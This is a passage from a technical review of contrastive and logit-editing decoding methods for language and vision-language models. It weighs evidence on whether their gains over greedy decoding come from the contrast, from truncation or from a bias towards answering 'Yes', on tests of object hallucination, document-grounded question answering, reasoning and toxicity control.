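| Mistral 7B | 92.4 | 49.9 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.7 | 53.8 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.8 | 62.4 | 89.8 |

With the constraint, every score stayed within two points of the unmodified model's. Part of the drop without it may come from a higher effective temperature rather than from the contrast. Bi and colleagues subtract 0.5 times the second run's log-probabilities from the first run's and don't rescale the result, which is the same as a contrast with α = 1 at a temperature of 2. Sampling at that temperature would produce more unlikely tokens even if the contrast itself were harmless.

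Chen and colleagues compared β = 0.1 with β = 0 for four contrastive methods on a model that takes images. For all four, the constraint reduced mentions of absent objects and raised F1. The comparison doesn't measure how much of such a gain truncation would produce without any contrast. In the captioning test, both settings also used top-k and top-p, but only after the contrast. These rules then rank tokens by their new probabilities, so they may not remove an implausible token that the contrast has promoted.

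Once a constraint is in place, the exact threshold seems to matter less. *SHIELD* (2025), another method for reducing hallucinations in image models, tried four thresholds from 0.20 to 0.35. The share of captions with an invented object stayed between 36.2% and 38.0%, with no clear trend. The paper concludes that the constraint blocks implausible content but has a limited role in reducing object hallucinations. This makes sense if the expert gives invented objects a fairly high probability, because a threshold then leaves them in.

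Many researchers simply adopt 0.1 for β. *PruneCD* (2025) does so to match Li and colleagues, and *LoopCD* (2026) uses the same value for two of its comparison methods. In *Delta*, Huang and Chen (2025) also fix β at 0.1 and vary only the other settings. Their amateur is the same model given the prompt with 70% of its tokens masked at random, and they use a contrast strength of 0.3.

Huang and Chen still found side effects at the usual threshold. On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, accuracy without sampling rose from 41.3% to 47.8%. The whole gain came from the unanswerable questions, where accuracy rose from 23.6% to 38.2%. On the answerable ones, it fell from 59.1% to 57.5%. Accuracy also fell by 0.3 points on a broad knowledge test that gives the model no passage to read.

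### The cost of a tight threshold

A higher β preserves more of the expert's first choices but makes sampled text less varied. In the four-token example, a β above 0.32 leaves two tokens and a β above 0.6 leaves one. At β = 1, sampling becomes greedy decoding except when tokens tie for first place. Bendre and colleagues found that sampled answers became steadily more like greedy ones as β rose. Nguyen and colleagues say that thresholds of 0.5 or more can keep text coherent at very high temperatures but typically make it less diverse. The loss of variety may not matter for a factual question with one right answer, but it does matter for a story, or when a developer samples several solutions to a problem and takes the most common answer.

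A tight threshold can also exclude a correct token. "1961", which has an expert probability of 0.1, always passes at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.2 it passes only if the top token has a probability of 0.5 or less.

Even a threshold of 0.1 is sometimes too strict. In one of Bi and colleagues' examples, the prompt states that London is in Australia and asks which continent the band Blur comes from. The model should follow the prompt, but even when instructed to do so, it gives "Europe" a logit of 22.7 and "Australia" 18.1. "Australia" is therefore about 1% as likely as "Europe", so a threshold of 0.1 removes it and the contrast cannot restore it. The constraint protects a confident answer whether or not it is the one the developer wants. Keeping "Australia" as a candidate would require a β below 0.01. The contrast would then be guaranteed to have no effect only when the top token's probability was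 above about 99%, instead of 90.9%, so it could overturn some right answers that the usual threshold protects.

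## Whether the contrast or the truncation produces the gains

When contrastive decoding improves a model's answers, the gains may come from the truncation used with it, or from the contrast favouring the same answer on every question. Researchers have tested these explanations mostly on models that take images, where contrastive decoding is a popular way to stop a model from mentioning objects that aren't there. For the best-known method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), truncation and a push towards the answer "Yes" account for most of the gains. For three related methods, the contrast itself may help, but the strongest evidence for this lacks a comparison with greedy decoding.

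### Four ways to build an amateur

Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), self-introspective decoding (SID) and attentional vision calibration (AvisC) resemble VCD in that their amateur is a weakened run of the same model.

VCD adds random noise to the amateur's copy of the image. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, argue that a model with a poor view of an image relies more on habits learned from text and on which objects usually appear together. In their example, as noise increases in a picture of a black banana, "black" becomes less likely and the model favours "yellow" and "green". Subtracting the amateur's prediction should therefore remove guesses that don't come from the image.

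In the version of ICD that Chen and colleagues tested, the misleading instruction tells the model that it is a "confused objects detector", and the image stays intact.

SID and AvisC work on the tokens that represent the image inside the model. LLaVA-1.5, the open model used in most of these experiments, has 576 such tokens. SID's amateur keeps only the 100 that receive the least attention in an early layer. AvisC does nearly the opposite, keeping the tokens that receive unusually high attention and setting the rest to zero. Woo, Kim and colleagues (*Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, 2024) chose these tokens because removing them barely changed the model's answers, while removing all the others often left "Yes" and "No" about equally likely. They concluded that the model gives a lot of attention to tokens that hold little detail about objects.

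### Two tests for invented objects

POPE consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Each subset has 3,000 questions, half about objects in the image and half about absent ones. The absent objects are chosen at random in one version, from common objects in another, and from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture in the "adversarial" version. The photographs come from three collections, including COCO and GQA. Because half the correct answers are "Yes", a model that answers "No" too often can raise its score by answering "Yes" more.

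The CHAIR test compares the objects named in a caption with a list of those in the picture. Its sentence score is the share of captions that name at least one invented object, and its second score is the share of all object mentions that are invented. Lower is better for both. CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object, so it misses invented objects of any other kind.

### A push towards "Yes"

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tests VCD on LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding. Truncation alone can't change a greedy answer, so any difference comes from the contrast. VCD raised accuracy on one POPE subset and lowered it on another. The two columns on the right can be calculated from the accuracy and the share of "Yes" answers, because half the objects asked about are in the images.

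| Subset and decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| COCO random, VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA adversarial, greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA adversarial, VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

VCD made the model say "Yes" more often on both subsets. This helped on the first, where the model had been missing many objects, and hurt on the second, where it already said "Yes" too often. But VCD is meant to prevent the model from saying "Yes" about absent objects, and it did so more often on both subsets. On the first, these errors rose from about 30 to about 117 in 1,500 questions, even though accuracy improved.

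VCD pushes answers towards "Yes" because it subtracts the amateur's predictions, which lean towards "No". On the first subset, the model said "Yes" to only 28.2% of questions when it saw the noisy image. The noise mostly hid objects instead of making the model imagine them. Yin and colleagues give an example in which the model wrongly counts four uncut fruits in a picture. As the noise increases, it counts three, then two, then none. VCD still gives the wrong answer, four.

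To show that such gains prove little, they built two sham methods that can't detect invented objects. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other switches the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. On the COCO random subset, these methods had accuracies of 87.6% and 89.6%, against 88.6% for VCD. On the GQA subset with common absent objects, where the model already said "Yes" about half the time, the second sham method cut accuracy from 84.0% to 79.8%, and VCD cut it to 82.5%.

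In July 2026, Bendre and colleagues tested the same explanation with their constant shift of the margin between "Yes" and "No". On the COCO questions, greedy decoding without any contrast scored 85.5%, VCD and ICD each scored 85.0%, and SID scored 85.9%. The best constant, 0.84 logits in favour of "Yes", scored 86.9%. This constant changes "No" to "Yes" whenever the model gives "Yes" at least a 30% chance relative to "No".

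Choosing the constant using the test questions gives it a slight advantage. A second comparison avoids this by replacing each method's varying shifts with their average. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.5% for VCD and from 85.9% to 86.4% for SID, and fell by 0.1 points for ICD. So for VCD and SID, variation in the contrast from one question to the next lost more correct answers than it gained.

A useful contrast should push false "Yes" answers towards "No" and leave true ones alone. VCD's contrast pushed 96.5% of the false ones further towards "Yes". The average push was nearly the same for false answers (3.32 logits) as for true ones (3.60 logits). In a random pair of one false and one true "Yes", the false one was pushed less towards "Yes" 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

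The figures were 64% for ICD and 69% for SID. These two results show a weak relation between the correction and hallucination, although Bendre and colleagues conclude that there is none. The relation helped little in practice. SID still pushed the average false answer 1.61 logits towards "Yes", and ICD's push on false answers differed from its push on true ones by only 0.11 logits.

### Less random sampling

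Many papers on contrastive decoding compare it with sampling, which truncation can improve. In Yin and colleagues' example, a model asked about a cell phone that isn't in the picture gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so sampling would give the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The usual plausibility threshold of 0.1 puts the cutoff at 9.12%, which removes "Yes", so the model always answers "No", as it would under greedy decoding.

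This example is just inside the range where truncation leaves a single token. If the probabilities were 90% and 10%, truncation would keep both answers and change nothing. Yin and colleagues' claim that truncation reduces sampling to greedy decoding is therefore too strong for the usual threshold. On the GQA random subset, LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.8% with plain sampling, 85.4% with truncation and 89.4% with greedy decoding. Truncation recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost to sampling on that subset, and about half on the COCO subsets.

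Truncation accounts for much of the apparent benefit of the contrastive methods. Across three models and three GQA subsets, truncation alone raised accuracy over sampling by an average of 1.4 points. The contrastive methods all include truncation, and their average gains were 2.0 points for VCD, 1.2 for SID and 0.9 for ICD. Part of VCD's extra gain may come from pushing the model towards answering "Yes". With LLaVA-1.5 on the GQA random subset, VCD reaches 86.6% accuracy, below the 89.4% that greedy decoding achieves without VCD.

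Leng and colleagues offer a partial defence in their original paper, where they tested VCD with several sampling methods, including greedy decoding. It improved accuracy in every case on the COCO random questions:

| Decoding | Without VCD | With VCD | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1% | 88.5% | 1.4 |
| Top-k, temperature 0.7 | 85.2% | 87.9% | 2.8 |
| Top-k | 83.0% | 87.5% | 4.5 |
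| Top-k, temperature 1.5 | 79.3% | 87.0% | 7.7 |

They take this as evidence that VCD works whatever the sampling method. VCD also helped under greedy decoding, so removing randomness can't be the whole explanation. But accuracy with VCD is nearly the same in every row, and the gain is large mainly where the baseline is poor. Greedy decoding without VCD would have achieved most of the gain seen under sampling.

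The remaining gain of 1.4 points fits Yin and colleagues' account. Precision, the share of "Yes" answers that are right, fell from 97.3% to 91.8%. That means false claims rose from about 31 to about 114 in 1,500 questions about absent objects, close to the numbers in Yin and colleagues' run.

Leng and colleagues also varied the truncation threshold on MME, a broader test of image understanding. On its questions about objects and their attributes, the score was 565 with plain sampling, 577 with VCD and no truncation, 592 at the usual threshold of 0.1 and 635 at 0.5. The 12-point gain without truncation is well within the variation between runs. They see the higher scores at higher thresholds as support for the plausibility constraint, but the scores could also rise this way if most of the benefit came from less random sampling.

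### Invented objects in captions

A push towards "Yes" can't directly explain results on captions, because the model isn't answering a yes-or-no question. Bendre and colleagues therefore ran CHAIR on 500 COCO images with three models. The percentages are captions with at least one invented object:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
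| VCD with truncation | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID with truncation | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Truncation alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. VCD uses the same truncation as truncation alone but did worse on all three, so its contrast appears to have cancelled some of the benefit. A contrastive method beat truncation alone in only one case, SID on LLaVA-1.5, by 1.6 points, or 8 captions out of 500.

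A control with random noise suggests that a difference of about two points may be chance. Bendre and colleagues kept the truncation on LLaVA-1.5 but replaced the contrast with Gaussian noise of the same average and spread. Noise matched to VCD scored 51.4%, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself, and noise matched to SID scored 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID. Both noise scores are about two points better than truncation alone, although random noise has no obvious way to make captions more accurate.

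Yin and colleagues found that the contrast made captions worse under greedy decoding, where truncation has no randomness to remove. The share of captions with an invented object rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and to 24.9% with SID. Both methods also lowered the model's MME score.

### Repairs and damage without truncation

Yin and colleagues urged researchers to report how many right answers a method turns wrong. Chen and colleagues did this in their November 2026 benchmark, CONCOR, which also removes truncation so that only the contrast can change an answer. Each of its 2,000 questions asks which one of five objects is visible in a photograph. The four wrong options include one that often appears with the objects in the photograph and one that suits the scene, so that at least some are tempting.

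The model sees each question five times with the options in different positions, and Chen and colleagues count it as right if at least three answers are right. LLaVA-1.5 got 71.1% of the questions right without any contrast, or 1,422 right and 578 wrong. The percentages in brackets are shares of these two groups:

| Method | Right answers broken | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy at α = 1 | Accuracy at α = 3 |
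|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 100 (7.0%) | 62 (10.7%) | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 8 (0.6%) | 135 (23.4%) | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 81 (5.7%) | 288 (49.8%) | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 15 (1.1%) | 255 (44.1%) | 83.1% | 87.2% |

SID's damage would matter more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. If the same rates held, SID would stop helping once the model was about 90% accurate without it. ICD and AvisC would help up to about 98%, and VCD only up to about 60%. But the rates differ between models. A larger LLaVA model was 87.2% accurate, close to SID's break-even point, and SID still raised its accuracy to 93.0%.

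Raising the strength α from 1 to 3 helped ICD and AvisC and harmed VCD and SID. By the margin rule, tripling the strength means the contrast can overturn a lead three times as large, whether the leading answer is right or wrong. The outcome depends on how often the contrast favours the right answer. Averaged over the wrong options, it did so on 98.3% of questions with AvisC and 93.6% with ICD, but on only 74.7% with SID and 41.6% with VCD. At α = 3, SID's accuracy was above the original 71.1%, but 4.3 points below its accuracy at α = 1.

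Chen and colleagues tried only these two strengths on one model. The weaker setting puts AvisC at a disadvantage, since Woo and colleagues recommend a strength of 2.5 for LLaVA-1.5. A strength of 3 is well beyond the intended range for VCD, for which Leng and colleagues use 1.

ICD's low rate of damage may not carry over to other models. On two versions of InstructBLIP, another open model, ICD lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 41.7% on one and from 21.8% to 12.8% on the other, which is below the 20% expected from picking one answer at random. SID and AvisC improved accuracy on all four models in the test, and VCD lowered it on all four.

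### Where the studies disagree

The three critical studies agree that VCD shifts yes-or-no answers towards "Yes", does no better than truncation alone on captions, and makes more right answers wrong than wrong answers right on a multiple-choice test. Leng and colleagues' results look better mainly because they compare VCD with sampling, or use questions that the model answers "No" too often.

Yin et al. and Bendre et al. conclude that contrastive decoding doesn't reduce invented objects at all, but neither group tested AvisC. Chen et al. found large gains on CONCOR from AvisC, SID and, on some models, ICD. Neither of the earlier explanations accounts for these gains. A push towards "Yes" can't help on CONCOR because its answers are letters from A to E, and there is no truncation.

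Some of Bendre and colleagues' measurements also fit with Chen and colleagues' results for SID. Bendre and colleagues identified the tokens that named objects among the ten most likely at each step while LLaVA-1.5 wrote captions. SID raised the scores of 58.7% of the real objects and lowered the scores of 61.2% of the invented ones. This was the only clear case of the intended pattern among nine combinations of model and method.

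However, the contrast can also make sampling less random without any help from truncation. Suppose the amateur has learned so little from its damaged input that it gives all five options the same logit. Subtracting it then has no effect on their order, but the factor 1 + α remains:

new logit = (1 + α) · expert − constant

This is the same as sampling from the expert at a temperature of 1 / (1 + α), which is 0.5 when α is 1 and 0.25 when α is 3. If the expert gives the right option 50%, one wrong option 20% and the others 10% each, the right option rises to 78% at α = 1 and 97% at α = 3, even though the amateur has added no information about the image. An amateur that ranks the options in the same order as the expert, but with proportionally smaller gaps, has a similar but weaker effect.

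Chen and colleagues sample all their answers at temperature 1 and report no greedy decoding results, so the effect could explain part of the gains. On a model that usually prefers the right option, it would repair many answers and break few, which is the pattern for ICD and AvisC. It would also produce further gains at α = 3.

POPE gives a rough check, because Chen and colleagues and Bendre and colleagues both tested LLaVA-1.5 on 9,000 COCO questions:

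| Decoding | Right when the object is present | Right when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Chen and colleagues) | 74.4% | 91.9% |
| AvisC with sampling (Chen and colleagues) | 76.0% | 93.0% |
| Greedy, no contrast (Bendre and colleagues) | 76.7% | 94.3% |

Chen and colleagues point out that AvisC improved both kinds of answer, which pushing answers towards "Yes" could not do. They interpret this as evidence that AvisC really suppresses invented objects. But greedy decoding did slightly better on both, so reduced randomness in sampling could explain the whole improvement. The comparison is only approximate, since the two groups may have worded their prompts differently. Woo and colleagues' tests of AvisC also use sampling, so they don't settle the question.

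Running greedy decoding on CONCOR's 2,000 images would be a more direct test. If it scored about 83% without any contrast, AvisC's advantage at α = 1 would probably come from making sampling less random. If it stayed near 71%, the contrast would be adding useful information about the image.

Even a real benefit on multiple-choice questions might not extend to captions. On AMBER, another test of image descriptions, AvisC slightly raised LLaVA-1.5's hallucination score from 46.4 to 48.0, while ICD lowered it to 40.2 and SID to 39.0. Chen and colleagues traced part of AvisC's problem to the way early words affect later ones. When the unmodified model continued captions that AvisC had begun, its object hallucination rate was 23.28%, compared with 21.26% when it continued its own.

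## Setting the contrast strength token by token

A contrast strong enough to correct one answer can turn another from right to wrong. In the image tests, raising the strength α from 1 to 3 on every question helped two methods and harmed two others. Several methods for text instead choose a new α for each token, or apply the contrast only to some tokens. These methods usually do less damage than a fixed strength, but they tend to miss the model's confident errors.

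### Overcorrecting when the document and the model agree

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced context-aware decoding (CAD) in *Trusting Your Evidence* for questions that come with a document. The expert is the model with the document in its prompt, and the amateur is the same model without it. CAD therefore favours tokens that the document makes more likely. In their example, the document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but a LLaMA model still answers "Two" because its training data is out of date.

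CAD works well when the document contradicts what the model learned in training. The NQ-Swap test replaces the answer in each document with a random name and counts the replacement as correct. With α = 1, CAD raised a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy on this test from 9.6% to 37.7%. With the original documents, CAD still helped most models, but it lowered an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model's accuracy from 85.5% to 82.5%. FLAN-T5 had already trained on these questions, so it needed less correction.

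In practice, even a document that supports the model's answer shifts some probabilities. If it shifted none, the contrast would be zero at any strength. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model answered "Michael Gambon" both without a document and with one that named Gambon, but CAD changed the answer to "Richard Harris", the first actor.

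Some invented probabilities for the World Cup question show how this happens. The older document lists only the 1978 and 1986 wins, which matches the model's own answer. The newer one adds the 2022 win.

| | "Two" | "Three" | "1978" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Older document | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Newer document | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

With the newer document, "Three" overtakes "Two" at α = 0.04. With the older document, "Two" is right, but "1978" overtakes it at α = 0.55 because its probability has grown fivefold. CAD with α = 1 therefore corrects the answer with the newer document but makes it wrong with the older one.

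### Letting the disagreement set α

AdaCAD, which Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, proposed, recalculates α at every token. It sets α equal to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the document. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2,

JSD = ½ · KL (P from M) + ½ · KL (Q from M)

Unlike KL divergence, JSD is symmetric, and with base-2 logarithms it always lies between 0 and 1.

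For the older document, the average distribution is 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. The two KL terms are 0.074 and 0.049, so α is 0.06. That is well below the 0.55 at which "1978" would win, so the answer stays "Two". For the newer document, the average distribution is 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The KL terms are 0.210 and 0.139, so α is 0.17, which is enough to change the answer to "Three". A fixed α of 0.2 would also get both answers right, so AdaCAD has an advantage only when no single strength suits all the questions.

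Wang and colleagues tested questions with and without conflict separately, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For the questions without conflict, they had the model answer from memory and then wrote those answers into the documents.

| Decoding | Accuracy when the document conflicts | Accuracy when it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| CAD, α = 1 | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

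When the document agreed with the model, CAD lost 24.2 points and AdaCAD lost only 1.8. But AdaCAD also gained less when the two conflicted, 11.2 points compared with 28.0 for CAD. AdaCAD's α doesn't separate the two cases sharply, since its highest value within an answer averaged 0.45 with conflict and 0.28 without.

AdaCAD improves accuracy only slightly over plain greedy decoding on ordinary questions. Across four models and five datasets other than NQ-Swap, it raised accuracy in ten cases and lowered it in ten, for an average gain of 0.2 points. On NQ-Swap, the average gain was 13 points.

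Wang and colleagues also tuned a fixed α for CAD on each of the five ordinary datasets, using an 8-billion-parameter model. Tuned CAD averaged 59.2%, AdaCAD 62.6% and greedy decoding 62.9%. Varying the strength worked better than the fixed strengths they chose, but greedy decoding, which uses no contrast, did at least as well as AdaCAD.

For summaries, α has a minimum of 0.3, because the first few words tend to be generic and show little divergence. This minimum makes the method stronger early on, but it also stops α from falling towards zero when the two predictions agree.

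JSD measures how much the document changes the prediction, and AdaCAD is based on the assumption that a larger change calls for more trust in the document. This assumption can fail when the document is misleading. Tao and Agrawal wrote documents that mention a plausible wrong answer, such as a nearby year, without supporting it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered 60.4% of the questions correctly without a document and 36.2% with a misleading one. AdaCAD lowered the accuracy with misleading documents to 31.4%, and CAD lowered it to 11.4%.

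### Deciding whether to use the document at all

COIECD uses a test for conflict instead of a sliding scale. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) introduced it, and *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) sets out the assumption behind the test. A token's surprise is −ln p, where p is its probability with the document. Entropy is the average surprise over a whole distribution, so it is low when a model is confident. COIECD assumes that a token doesn't conflict with the model's memory if

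|surprise with the document − entropy without it| < γ

The decoder then scores conflicting and non-conflicting tokens differently.

In the World Cup example, the entropy without a document is 0.39 nats. With the newer document, "Three" has a surprise of 0.80, which is 0.40 above that entropy. With the older document, the wrong answer "1978" has a surprise of 1.39, which is nearly 1.0 above it. Any γ low enough to flag "Three" would therefore also flag "1978".

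The COIECD paper reports steady performance with and without conflict. But Wang and colleagues found that COIECD scored below greedy decoding in both cases on their 70-billion-parameter model (50.8% with conflict and 83.6% without). It did better on Llama 2, where its average over six datasets equalled AdaCAD's.

Tao and Agrawal go further and sometimes drop the document's influence entirely. At each token, their decoder applies these rules in order:

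1. If the JSD is at most 0.3 and the model without the document puts its top token at least 0.30 in probability ahead of the next, use the prediction without the document.
2. Otherwise, if the prediction with the document has a lead of at least 0.05, use that prediction.
3. Otherwise, use a contrast.

Under greedy decoding, the first rule reproduces the original token, whereas even a small contrast could change it. If the rule applies at every step, the whole answer is unchanged.

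The JSD limit involves a tradeoff between preserving the model's correct answers and fixing its wrong ones. The table shows the accuracy of a simpler version of the decoder, which uses only the first rule as a gate, on three sets of questions. The model originally answered the first two sets correctly and the third wrongly.

| JSD limit | Document repeats the right answer | Misleading document | Document corrects the model |
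|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 90.2% |
| 0.3 | 96.8% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 94.4% | 45.5% |

These figures are probably too favorable to the method, because Tao and Agrawal chose the limit using the same questions, and the first two sets contain only correct answers that the model was very confident in. Still, the decoder needed the contrast for fewer than 2% of tokens, and most of the benefit came from choosing the better of two ordinary predictions.

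### What a fixed contrast did to reasoning

The same problem appears in reasoning without documents, where a single answer can contain hundreds of tokens. In *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Sean O'Brien and Mike Lewis contrasted LLaMA models with a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur at a fixed strength. The gains were largest on grade-school word problems, and factual recall got slightly worse. With the 65-billion-parameter expert at α = 0.5, accuracy rose by 4.7 points on one set of algebra problems and fell by 1.3 on another. Accuracy did not improve on a harder mathematics test, and all four model sizes lost 0.4 to 3.6 points on a commonsense test.

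The best strength also depended on the model and the task. On the grade-school problems, α = 0.5 was best for the three smaller experts, but 0.25 was best for the largest. On a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, accuracy kept rising as α increased, from 84.2% without a contrast to 88.0% at α = 1. On easy science questions, α = 1 lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 76.9%.

O'Brien and Lewis read answers to 100 word problems and sorted the errors by type. With the contrast, missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21, but arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8. These counts are small, but the contrast also slightly lowered accuracy at every model size on a separate test of bare arithmetic. A contrast may help a model decide which step comes next but make it more likely to write the wrong result.

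### Intervening only where the model is uncertain

*Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces minimal test-time intervention (MTI), which applies guidance only when the model is uncertain, meaning that the entropy of its next-token distribution is above a set limit. The amateur is the same model with the words "OUTPUT ERROR" added to its input, and the guidance weight is 1.5, or α = 0.5. An entropy limit of 0.5 nats corresponds to about an 80–20 split between two tokens.

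MTI assumes that reasoning errors start at uncertain tokens. In support, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found higher entropy in wrong answers than in right ones, mostly because of a few very uncertain tokens. They compared the method with guidance at every token on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, using greedy decoding. The scores are averages:

| Model | No guidance | Guidance at every token | Guidance above 0.5 nats | Share of tokens guided |
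|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.7 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 21.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 66.8 | 67.7 | 68.5 | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4 | 79.4 | 82.8 | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.3 | 82.5 | 85.3 | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 | 86.0 | 89.6 | 31.2% |

Selective guidance did best on all five models. On the science questions, it raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's score from 29.3% to 51.5%, partly because the baseline was poor, as greedy decoding made the model repeat itself.

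The direct evidence that guiding confident tokens does harm is weaker. On 30 competition mathematics problems, each sampled eight times, Qwen3-8B scored 73.8% without guidance. Guiding only tokens above 1.5 nats raised this to 78.3%, and guiding only those at or below 1.5 lowered it to 71.7%. The drop is five answers out of 240, which could easily be chance. On the same problems, Ling-mini-2.0 gained 5 points at a setting that guided only one token in 10,000.

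Confident tokens seldom change under guidance, but they are so numerous that rare changes add up.

### An informative amateur and a noisy one

*LoopCD* (2026) measured this with Huginn, a model that passes its internal state through the same layers 32 times before it writes each token. LoopCD uses the prediction after the last pass as the expert and the prediction after an earlier pass, usually the eighth, as the amateur. DoLa, an older method, similarly contrasts the layers of an ordinary model.

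The strength is fixed, but the contrast has more effect on hard tokens, which the paper defines as those whose lead over the nearest rival shrinks by more than 1.5 logits between its peak and the final pass. On grade-school mathematics, the contrast changed the top choice at 8.78% of hard tokens and 0.82% of easy ones. The paper presents this as natural selectivity, but easy tokens outnumbered hard ones by more than eight to one, so these rates imply about 430 changes to easy tokens and 550 to hard ones.

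As a control, the researchers built a noisy amateur by adding random noise to the model's final internal state. They also tested MTI, and ran everything on a second looped model, Ouro. The table gives accuracy on grade-school mathematics and a coding test:

| Decoding | Huginn, mathematics | Huginn, coding | Ouro, mathematics | Ouro, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 33.2% | 24.4% | 78.7% | 69.5% |
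| MTI | 33.5% | 25.0% | 76.9% | 70.7% |
| Noisy amateur | 33.4% | 23.8% | 77.0% | 72.0% |
| LoopCD, tuned for each test | 36.6% | 30.5% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| LoopCD, one setting per model | 36.4% | 30.5% | 79.8% | 71.3% |

The noisy amateur gave no consistent benefit, which suggests that an amateur has to make informative mistakes to be useful. The comparison favours tuned LoopCD, because the researchers tried up to nine settings for it and only one for the noisy amateur. With one setting per model, LoopCD still beats the noisy amateur on Huginn but scores slightly lower on Ouro's coding test.

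Restricting LoopCD to hard tokens raised Huginn's mathematics accuracy from 33.2% to 35.7% while affecting 10.7% of tokens. Restricting it to easy tokens raised accuracy to 34.7%, and applying it to all tokens raised it to 36.4%. Leaving alone the tokens the model is confident about is therefore not always best for accuracy.

It would have prevented some damage, though. In one case, Huginn correctly wrote 43 × 3 = 129, and LoopCD changed it to 1,293. Both predictions favoured the correct "2" after the "1", but the amateur gave it a slightly higher probability, so the contrast promoted a comma. Overall, LoopCD repaired 1.49 answers for each one it broke. Given the net gain, that implies it repaired roughly 130 answers and broke roughly 90, about a fifth of those Huginn originally got right.

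### Confident errors

AdaCAD, COIECD and MTI can all fail to correct an error that a model makes confidently. Suppose a model and its amateur both give a wrong answer a probability of 0.95 and the right one 0.05. The JSD is zero, so AdaCAD sets α to zero. COIECD relies on a difference between the two predictions, and here there is none. The entropy is 0.20 nats, so MTI with a limit of 0.5 doesn't intervene.

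An error can also remain when the amateur's logits differ from the expert's. In the earlier example from Bi and colleagues, the model ranks "Europe" above "Australia" even though the prompt points to "Australia". The prompt cut the lead of "Europe" from 13.7 logits to 4.6, and contrasting the predictions with and without the prompt would need an α of 0.51 to make "Australia" win. Counting only these two tokens, the JSD is about 0.005, because the prompt changed the logits a great deal but moved hardly any probability. AdaCAD would therefore apply a hundredth of the strength required.

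The entropy in this case is about 0.05 nats. The lowest threshold that Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested, 0.1 nats, would have skipped this token, even though it meant guiding about half of all tokens on the three Qwen3 models.

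## Logit editing with experts, classifiers, biases and masks

In the contrasts so far, the amateur was a weaker or less informed version of the model. To control a text's tone, developers instead compare two models that differ in tone, or have a classifier judge each possible next token. Tone control reduces toxic language but also makes the text less fluent, by an amount that varies widely between methods. Developers can also ban tokens outright to guarantee an output's form, such as valid JSON, a format that software can read. However, bans can change which valid output the model produces.

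### A toxic and a non-toxic helper

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steer a base model with two helper models. The expert learns from online comments that no annotator marked as toxic. The anti-expert learns from comments that at least half the annotators did. The difference between them changes the base model's logits:

new logit = base + α · (expert − anti-expert)

Both helper models produce text in the style of online comments, so subtracting one's logits from the other's mostly cancels that style and leaves the difference in toxicity. If the base model is also used as the expert, this is ordinary contrastive decoding.

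The formula multiplies each token's base probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α. If the expert gives a strange token 50 times the probability that the anti-expert does, setting α = 2 multiplies the token's base probability by 2,500 before rescaling. A token that started at 1 in 10,000 can then become about as likely as sensible words.

DExperts therefore keeps only the base model's top-p tokens, with p = 0.9. It then adds the difference between the helpers' logits to the logits of those tokens and samples.

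DExperts still works with a short list of candidate tokens. Through OpenAI's interface, Liu and colleagues could see only the 100 most probable tokens of a GPT-3 model at each step. Limited to those tokens, DExperts cut the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%, with 25 continuations per prompt.

### Classifiers and mixing

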